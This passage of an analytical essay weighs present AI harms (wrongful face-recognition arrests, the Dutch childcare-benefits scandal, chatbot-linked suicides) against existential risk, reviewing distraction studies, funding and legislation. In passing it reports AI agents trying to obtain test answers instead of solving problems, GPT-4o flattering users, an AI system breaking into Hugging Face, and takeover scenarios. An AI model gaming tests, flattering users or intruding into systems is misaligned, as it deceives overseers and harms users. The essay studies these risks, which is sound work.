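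The model was only part of the cause. Officials used it to help choose whom to investigate, but the ruinous demands came from a severe law that officials and judges applied harshly. Officials also suspected some families because of the childcare agency they used, and the false accusations had begun eight years before the model was introduced. Nobody has worked out how many families would have escaped harm without the model.

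Parents and their lawyers raised the alarm first. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax office and now the state secretary in charge of redress, warned in an internal memo that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the office that August, and journalists and two members of parliament spent the next two years forcing the details into the open. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, and he was back in office with a new coalition a year later.

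By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for compensation, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Recognised victims had received €40,400 on average. The total came to more than €1.7 billion, according to official answers to the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

But many parents are claiming for further losses. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is expected to miss this target. Courts have removed more than 3,500 children from affected families since 2005, and an estimated 5% have returned, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. A state commission will not reassess individual files for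 now, so most of these families cannot find out whether the accusations led to their children's removal.

The compensation scheme has made mistakes in the other direction too. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million. The official totals imply about 42,000 recognised parents, so if NRC's sources are right, nearly half should not have qualified. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this as well, and the real victims waited longer as a result.

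### Deaths linked to chatbots

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot he had written. "Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that fluent text leads people to imagine a mind behind it. In March 2023, the same week the paper's authors replied to the pause letter, a Belgian newspaper published a widow's account of her husband's suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change.

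Most of the lawsuits are American, and bereaved parents brought the first ones. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

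The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides.

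The cause of these deaths is harder to establish than the cause of a wrongful arrest. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others. The number of deaths among users is therefore a poor measure of the harm chatbots do, and each case depends on what is in the conversation. Records of these conversations do exist, however, and courts can order companies to produce them.

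California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, about 20 months after Setzer's death. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. The other two responses took longer. Detroit's police announced stricter rules seven years after Garvie's report, and the Dutch government resigned almost four years after Palmen's memo.

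People who worry about existential risk often say that governments recognise it too late, and much the same happened with these harms. Early warnings came from people with little power to act on them, and officials responded only after others had been hurt. Unlike an existential catastrophe, though, these harms left survivors who could sue and give evidence.

### Certain harms and larger losses

Present harms are certain in one sense, because nobody disputes that Kimberlee Williams went to jail for something she did not do. But it is much less certain how many people AI has harmed or how large a part it played, and the Dutch government could not reliably identify its own victims.

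The usual reply is that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but smaller one. The skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is about 31 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots or face recognition.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because governments have to choose between particular measures. A programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 31,000 lives on average, which would be excellent value. But nobody can check whether a programme has done so, and a misguided one could increase the risk. By contrast, police searches in Detroit fell by 91% after 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many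 crimes went unsolved as a result, but researchers could find out.

Certainty is therefore a good reason to prefer a proven measure to an unproven one that costs about as much. It can't justify putting present harms first in general unless the risk of extinction is close to zero. Hanna and Bender believe it is, partly because they think language models cannot reason and resemble "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that answer questions at random. If they were right, this would support a strong priority for present harms. But an AI system has since found an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, which a system that answered at random could not have done. Buolamwini's argument is stronger because it holds even if AI systems become very capable.

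### Identifiable and statistical victims

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people give generously to save a particular child but hardly notice when a cut in hospital spending causes a few more deaths among people they can't name. He called these statistical deaths.

For a 2007 paper, the psychologists Deborah Small and Paul Slovic and the economist George Loewenstein invited people to donate some of the $5 they had just earned. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. This looks like a bias, since learning that millions of others are hungry is no reason to give Rokia less. But the effect may be weak. A 2016 review of such experiments found a correlation of only 0.05, and a replication published in 2023 found no effect.

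Some philosophers defend the preference on principle, arguing that a decision should be justifiable to each person separately, so that many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one very serious one. Suppose a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or install ventilation that reduces the risk of death for each of 1,000 other miners by 0.2 percentage points. The ventilation would save two lives on average, but none of the 1,000 has as strong a complaint as the trapped miner. Critics reply that the people the ventilation would save have just as much to lose, and that it is only an accident that nobody can identify them.

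The principle supports the present-harms position less than its advocates might hope. Osorio and the Raines are identified victims, but the next person police wrongly arrest is a statistical victim, like the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. A rule about warrants protects people nobody can yet name. A 1% risk of extinction would also expose every living person to a 1% chance of death, which is five times the reduction in risk that the ventilation offers each miner. Each person would therefore have a fairly serious complaint of their own.

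The claim that victims are owed justice now doesn't depend on this principle, and it is the best reason for giving present harms priority. A person who has been wronged has a claim against the wrongdoer, who cannot refuse it because the money would do more good elsewhere. The Dutch government may not tell the families it falsely accused to wait because pandemics or superintelligence could be worse. This priority is strong, but it applies only to the compensation, apologies and return of children that officials and companies owe. It does not determine which AI law a parliament should write next or which research a foundation should fund.

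### Remedies and responsibility

Wrongful arrests have a known remedy that takes fairly few resources, which is requiring police to find independent evidence before they ask for a warrant. Two police departments had the same match in the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant.

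But knowing the rule has not been enough, since the police department in Osorio's case already had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Better software won't solve the problem by itself either. The best algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, but a more accurate search can still return an innocent lookalike. Breaking the rule needs to have consequences, such as personal liability for the officer. More than 20 American jurisdictions have taken the simpler course of banning police use of face recognition.

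The remedies are less certain in the other two cases. The Dutch government has a test for discrimination in public bodies, but its interior minister has kept it voluntary. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are presumably the ones that matter most. Governments should adopt cheap and effective remedies now where they exist, whatever they think about extinction. Police, for example, can look for corroborating evidence without taking anything away from work on AI safety. Having a remedy available is a reason to act now, but it does not make wrongful arrest a more important problem than extinction.

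Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors insist that accountability lies with the builders of AI, not with the "artifacts". In practice, the builders and users of a system can each blame the other. Gatlin is suing the police and Amazon Web Services, whose software the police allegedly used. Amazon replies that its terms forbid police to use the comparison feature in criminal investigations. In the Kentucky case, the detective claimed an immunity that often protects American officials from such suits.

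Courts can eventually hold someone responsible for present harms, which arguably weakens the case for putting those harms first when lawmakers write new rules. A company that knows it may have to pay for a death has some reason to prevent it. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so only rules made beforehand could have any effect. The best answer is that lawsuits serve victims poorly. A lawsuit cannot give Gatlin back 17 months of his life, and most victims never find out that an algorithm was involved.

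### Whether talk of doom suits companies

The last claim is that talk of catastrophe protects AI companies from scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* argues that a threat that has not yet arrived is strategically useful because it creates urgency and nobody can disprove it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, shortly after suggesting that regulation might force his company to leave Europe. The European rules were about copyright, privacy and policing, and all of them could have burdened OpenAI immediately. Sarah Myers West complains in AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future".

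Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more broadly that talk of superintelligence moves the debate away from who holds power today. This might happen even if every executive were sincere.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the Dutch tax office and American police departments had nothing to gain from talk of superintelligence. The suspicion fits the chatbot cases better, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement, and OpenAI and Google later faced lawsuits over deaths.

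Companies' interests are also mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic harm from AI, which is hard to explain if fears of such harm simply benefit the company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio does not run an AI company.

A conflict of interest does not make a claim false, whether the claim comes from a company or a researcher. Lawmakers should still be wary when a company asks for rules about future systems while fighting liability for present ones. The company's motives give them a reason to keep present harms in any AI law the industry helps to write, but no reason to think the larger danger is unreal.

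## Whether the two concerns compete for attention, money and law-making

People who want present harms to come first often also make the distraction claim, which is that present harms would get more attention, money or legislation if fewer people had warned about existential risk.

### How warnings could divert attention

Many critics claimed in 2023 that concern about extinction diverts effort from other problems with AI, but did not explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), a Noema essay by three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, does explain it. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public debate tends to focus on the same few subjects. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders pay for what society treats as a priority. The essay argues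 that making extinction a global priority would therefore take effort away from problems such as privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

Richards and colleagues also describe a conflict that would remain even if attention were unlimited. Restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

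Richards and colleagues claim that the competition runs one way, so that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms but "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone would make the competition run both ways, because an hour that a legislator spends on face recognition is an hour not spent on biological weapons. The asymmetry therefore also depends on the premise that work on present harms reduces existential risk anyway. Richards and colleagues believe this, partly because they expect people to have several chances to stop a rogue superintelligence. They also concede that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, so total attention may grow.

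The claim is hard to test when total coverage is growing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, and 80 of them concern present harms. Warnings about extinction then become news, and the total rises to 300, of which 150 concern present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of those articles has nearly doubled. If the popularity of ChatGPT alone would have led to 200 articles about present harms, the warnings reduced that coverage by 50 articles. If it would have led to only 100, the warnings increased it by 50. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so neither a falling share nor a rising total shows whether they reduced coverage of present harms.

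The most careful examination of the argument is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

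Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than warnings about existential risk, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

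Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent an AI takeover. Their conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a lack of evidence for distraction does not show that there is none. Their counterexamples are mostly individual laws and company statements from 2023 and 2024. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

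Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that present harms get too little attention. It would not be evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. An asteroid on course for Earth would distract governments from almost everything else, but the distraction would not change its course. The size of the risk does affect how much a distraction matters.

### What headlines do to people's concerns

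The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

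The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale.

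| What participants rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. In the first study they also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, rather than distracting participants from it. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

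Only one result points towards distraction. In the second study, participants' ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. After a correction for the large number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study found no such fall, and its figures are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. But it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one, so it was not an exact repeat. The article's title is therefore a little too confident. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

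The experiments also leave out the scarcity that the distraction claim depends on. Someone filling in a rating scale can give both kinds of harm a high score, whereas a parliament with limited time has to choose between them. The first two studies did ask people to rank risks and consider signing a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years, while people copy each other's concerns.

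*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites these results as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

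*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, interprets the experiments in much the same way, as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but not as evidence about which subjects institutions take up, fund or regulate. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This distinction between individuals and institutions seems right, because most critics were worried about regulators and funders, not about how newspaper readers would answer a survey.

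A separate message test suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who talk only about extinction may therefore be losing people who would have listened to a different message, but they are probably not drawing them away from campaigns about jobs.

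### Searches, news and research

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an observational analysis from December 2023. Its author works in AI governance and considers himself closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He looked at what happened after the pause letter and the extinction statement made that risk widely known in the spring of 2023.

Researchers and campaigners known for their work on present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all had sudden jumps. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose too.

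He then tried to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most of the other subjects, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

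The copyright result is the clearest sign of distraction in these data, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The favourable result for Bender is just as uncertain, because the method assumes that no other event affected both sets of searches, and many events in the spring of 2023 could have done so. Bender was a prominent critic of the pause letter, for example, so people may have looked her up because she was arguing with those who feared extinction. The author admitted that his causal model was inaccurate and called his evidence weak. He also came to think that the dispute about distraction was unimportant, because it would disappear if people agreed on how large the risks were.

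*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, while 13.0% mentioned discrimination and bias, 13.6% privacy and about a quarter economic risks such as job losses. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%.

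These rough figures are evidence against the idea that extinction took over the news. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and a language model did most of the sorting. They also counted a front-page story the same as a short item inside the paper. The sample ends well before the break-in at Hugging Face, which probably increased the share of articles about loss of control.

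Experts don't seem to share a focus on extinction either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from 24 risk areas, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have got 12.5%. The short time frame may have led some to leave out a danger they expect after 2030.

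Researchers working on the two concerns rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms, and AI safety, which tends to study the risks of more capable systems. Using a language model to assess each paper, they found that about 95% did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, more often from the ethics side, while 59 tried to bring the two fields together. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

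This separation makes it less likely that safety research grew by recruiting established ethics researchers. But the two fields can still compete for students, university posts and grants without citing each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding. Their collection of papers can't show which side is winning, because they collected roughly equal numbers from each.

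### Where the money comes from

The 2023 analysis also found no sign in grants that organisations working on present harms had lost support. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, more than twice its previous grant. It also gave $1.1 million to DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often take months to decide on grants, so these decisions came too early to show a slow change in donors' priorities.

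Funding for AI safety has since grown substantially. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updates regularly, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, of which the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $409 million and $1 billion respectively. Many of these figures are Manifund's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Not all of the money goes to preventing extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for instance, includes the effects of AI on young people.

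Funding on the other side has grown more modestly. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for Humanity AI, an initiative covering subjects such as work, education and democracy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since neither covers all the spending on its side, but safety funders clearly have much more to spend.

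A large funding gap does not show that one side took money from the other. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had long been in the field. AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who also support about a dozen other causes. If they had never heard of existential risk from AI, they would more likely have given their AI safety money to one of those causes than to a campaign against face recognition.

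The funding gap could still draw attention away from the less-funded concern indirectly. A well-funded field can pay for more policy researchers, fellowships and meetings with legislators, and so influence what officials think AI policy is about. It can also offer better salaries to graduates who might have worked on either concern. Grant totals don't show how much this matters, but researchers could study it by following the careers of people who applied for jobs in both fields, or by checking whether legislators' questions change after new policy groups open.

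### Whether it has displaced laws

Parliamentary time is harder to expand than news coverage or philanthropy, so competition between the two concerns should be easiest to find in law-making. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk was being discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. At the summit, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable, provided that somebody does address those problems.

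The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is a clearer case of displacement because it dropped subjects such as bias and privacy. Governments can get advice on these subjects elsewhere, but they now get less of it from a report that many of them commissioned together.

The laws show much less sign of one concern displacing the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which removed its provisions on both concerns. Four months later he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Congress has still passed no comparable law on frontier models.

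California has also dealt with both. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. In the autumn of 2025, he signed the frontier AI law SB 53 and the law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. But California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so its time is less scarce than Congress's.

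If one concern is distracting from the other anywhere, Congress since July 2026 is a likely place. Many of its recent AI proposals concern rogue agents, and Klonick worries that kill switches will crowd out other rules. Researchers could test this fairly directly by counting the hearings, bills and staff devoted to each concern before and after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The European delay

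Recent events in the European Union seem to fit the distraction claim very well. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and decisions about benefits, which could have helped people like the Dutch parents. It also has rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess dangers including loss of control. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to begin that same month, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

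When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, a reason unrelated to extinction. European standards bodies were responsible for writing them, and experts from industry did much of the work. The rules for general-purpose models relied instead on a code of practice, which a different group of experts drafted in less than a year. Some officials and specialists could have worked on either, so the code may have slowed the standards a little. But the standards probably took longer mainly because they covered a much wider variety of products and uses.

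In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European businesses had also called for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses and very little on general-purpose models. Timing and cost may be a more ordinary explanation for this difference than fear of existential risk. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the strictest of them applied to a few developers, most of them American. The rules for high-risk uses would have imposed costs on thousands of European companies.

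The wider politics also suggest that industry pressure was the cause. The Commission was trying to make European business more competitive by simplifying many laws, and it proposed to loosen rules on data protection and environmental reporting as well. Worry about superintelligence can't explain the change to environmental reporting.

The amending law is also evidence that legislators had time for present harms, because they used it to add a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models also meet a request from some of the same critics, since developers must publish a summary of their training data and "Stochastic Parrots" had called for that kind of disclosure.

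Attention to existential risk may still have made the delay easier to defend, because the Commission could point to its new powers over frontier models as proof that it was still regulating AI. This is speculative, whereas the late standards and the lobbying are on record. Finishing the standards would probably have done more to save the August 2026 deadline than persuading people to stop talking about extinction.

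## Whether work on one concern helps with the other

Work on either present harms or existential risk could help with the other, even if the two concerns sometimes compete. They may have common causes, present harms may build up into an existential catastrophe, or the same measures may guard against both.

### Common causes

Brauner and Chan answered the distraction claim in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in 2023. They were doctoral students who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They argue that both kinds of danger arise partly because nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. They also blame competition, which rewards companies for releasing AI before testing it properly, and the lack of anyone to hold those companies to account.

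One of their examples is an algorithm that an American health system used to offer extra care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to get the test answers instead of solving the problems. In both cases, a system did well on a measure that was a poor substitute for what people wanted.

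Problems with the same cause may still need different solutions. Obermeyer's team had the algorithm predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, but this did not show how to stop an agent from cheating. The technical problem is also not always the cause of the harm. When facial recognition software returns an innocent lookalike, it has worked roughly as its designers intended, and the police then rely on it too much. Brauner and Chan also cite the Dutch benefits scandal, but a harsh law caused much of the harm there.

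Chatbots are a better example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in trials liked the update, so OpenAI went ahead, then withdrew it within days. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* suggests that GPT-4o's extreme flattery may have played a significant part in several suicides. A model trained to win approval may tell people what they want to hear, and a more capable one might hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. Research on making models honest even when users dislike the answer could therefore help with both concerns, and so could giving testers the authority to delay a release.

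The security researcher Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, places the harms on a single spectrum by how capable AI must be to cause them. Software already influences decisions about parole and health care. Mass surveillance would need slightly better models, mass unemployment much better ones, and extinction better ones still. Carlini, who was moving from Google to Anthropic when he wrote this, wants the two camps to stop fighting and first persuade everyone else that there is something to worry about. This is sensible advice about persuasion, but it is a weaker reason to expect work at one end of the spectrum to help at the other, since a filter for fraudulent emails, for example, will not stop an AI takeover.

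### Many small harms, one collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writing on the subject describes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly ends or cripples humanity. In the standard example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh also describes accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller AI harms gradually weaken the systems that society relies on, until a shock that people would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

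Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made reliable news hard to find, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The harms become dangerous because each makes the others harder to contain, even though no single AI system is powerful enough to cause them all.

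An example with invented numbers shows how moderate harms could have such a large effect. Suppose a society has five safeguards that fail independently, each in 10% of severe shocks, and it collapses only if all five fail. It would then collapse in one severe shock out of 100,000. If AI harms raised each failure rate to 50%, it would collapse in one out of 32. Restoring just one safeguard to its original reliability would then make collapse five times less likely, so work on a present harm could reduce existential risk.

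One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can spread around the world, but it doesn't show that the world would be unable to recover. Her claim that the collapse would be permanent is the least supported part of her argument, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea further.

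She also accepts that not all social harms have existential implications. This limits how far her argument supports people who want present harms to come first. A wrongful arrest matters because someone has lost months of their life. If lawmakers cared about it only as a step towards the collapse of civilisation, they could reasonably ignore most wrongful arrests.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock or a disobedient AI. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people, however imperfectly: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot function without people. Pay for work has accounted for about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need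 taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have strong reasons to replace people, and those that didn't would lose out to rivals. People would then lose the influence that comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

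A loss of influence in one area would also weaken people in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. If a government paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Eventually, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, leaving some unable to afford necessities. Even if everyone lived comfortably, Kulveit and colleagues would regard losing control over humanity's future as an enormous loss of potential.

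All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so testing models one at a time before release would not reveal the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that this risk would have to be managed largely after release, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. People who worry about jobs and welfare are already asking for much the same measures.

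Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts portray the public as too passive and the feedback between AI and society as only making matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI, as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike, and expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt it at different speeds. People might even react to the prospect of superintelligence strongly enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

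The results of the 2026 midterms support Jedlička to some extent, since voters passed most of the proposed local restrictions on data centres long before AI had replaced most workers. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect that those who hold back will lose out to competitors and that AI-assisted police will make protest less effective. Jedlička's best-known example, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, is awkward for his argument because he admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest broke out. By then it might be too late, because strikes work only if employers still need the workers.

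### Recognising a gradual catastrophe

If either gradual account is right, part of the existential risk is already materialising, and researchers could find evidence of it before superintelligence exists. However, deepfakes and job losses would occur even if they never led to a collapse, so they are weak evidence that one is coming. Signs that these harms were reinforcing one another, or that institutions were taking longer to recover from each shock, would be stronger evidence. Ecologists treat slower recovery as a possible sign that an ecosystem is approaching a tipping point.

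Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether new laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures could show that people are losing influence, but researchers do not yet know at what point the loss would become irreversible.

A gradual catastrophe could therefore go unrecognised even if it gave plenty of warning. People might acknowledge each harm without seeing them all as parts of one danger, or might consider none of them serious enough to give up the benefits of AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economy could grow rapidly in the meantime, so the usual statistics would look good. There might be no equivalent of the break-in at Hugging Face for Congress to investigate. People could still recognise the catastrophe afterwards, but they would no longer have the power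 to reverse it.

### Measures that serve both concerns

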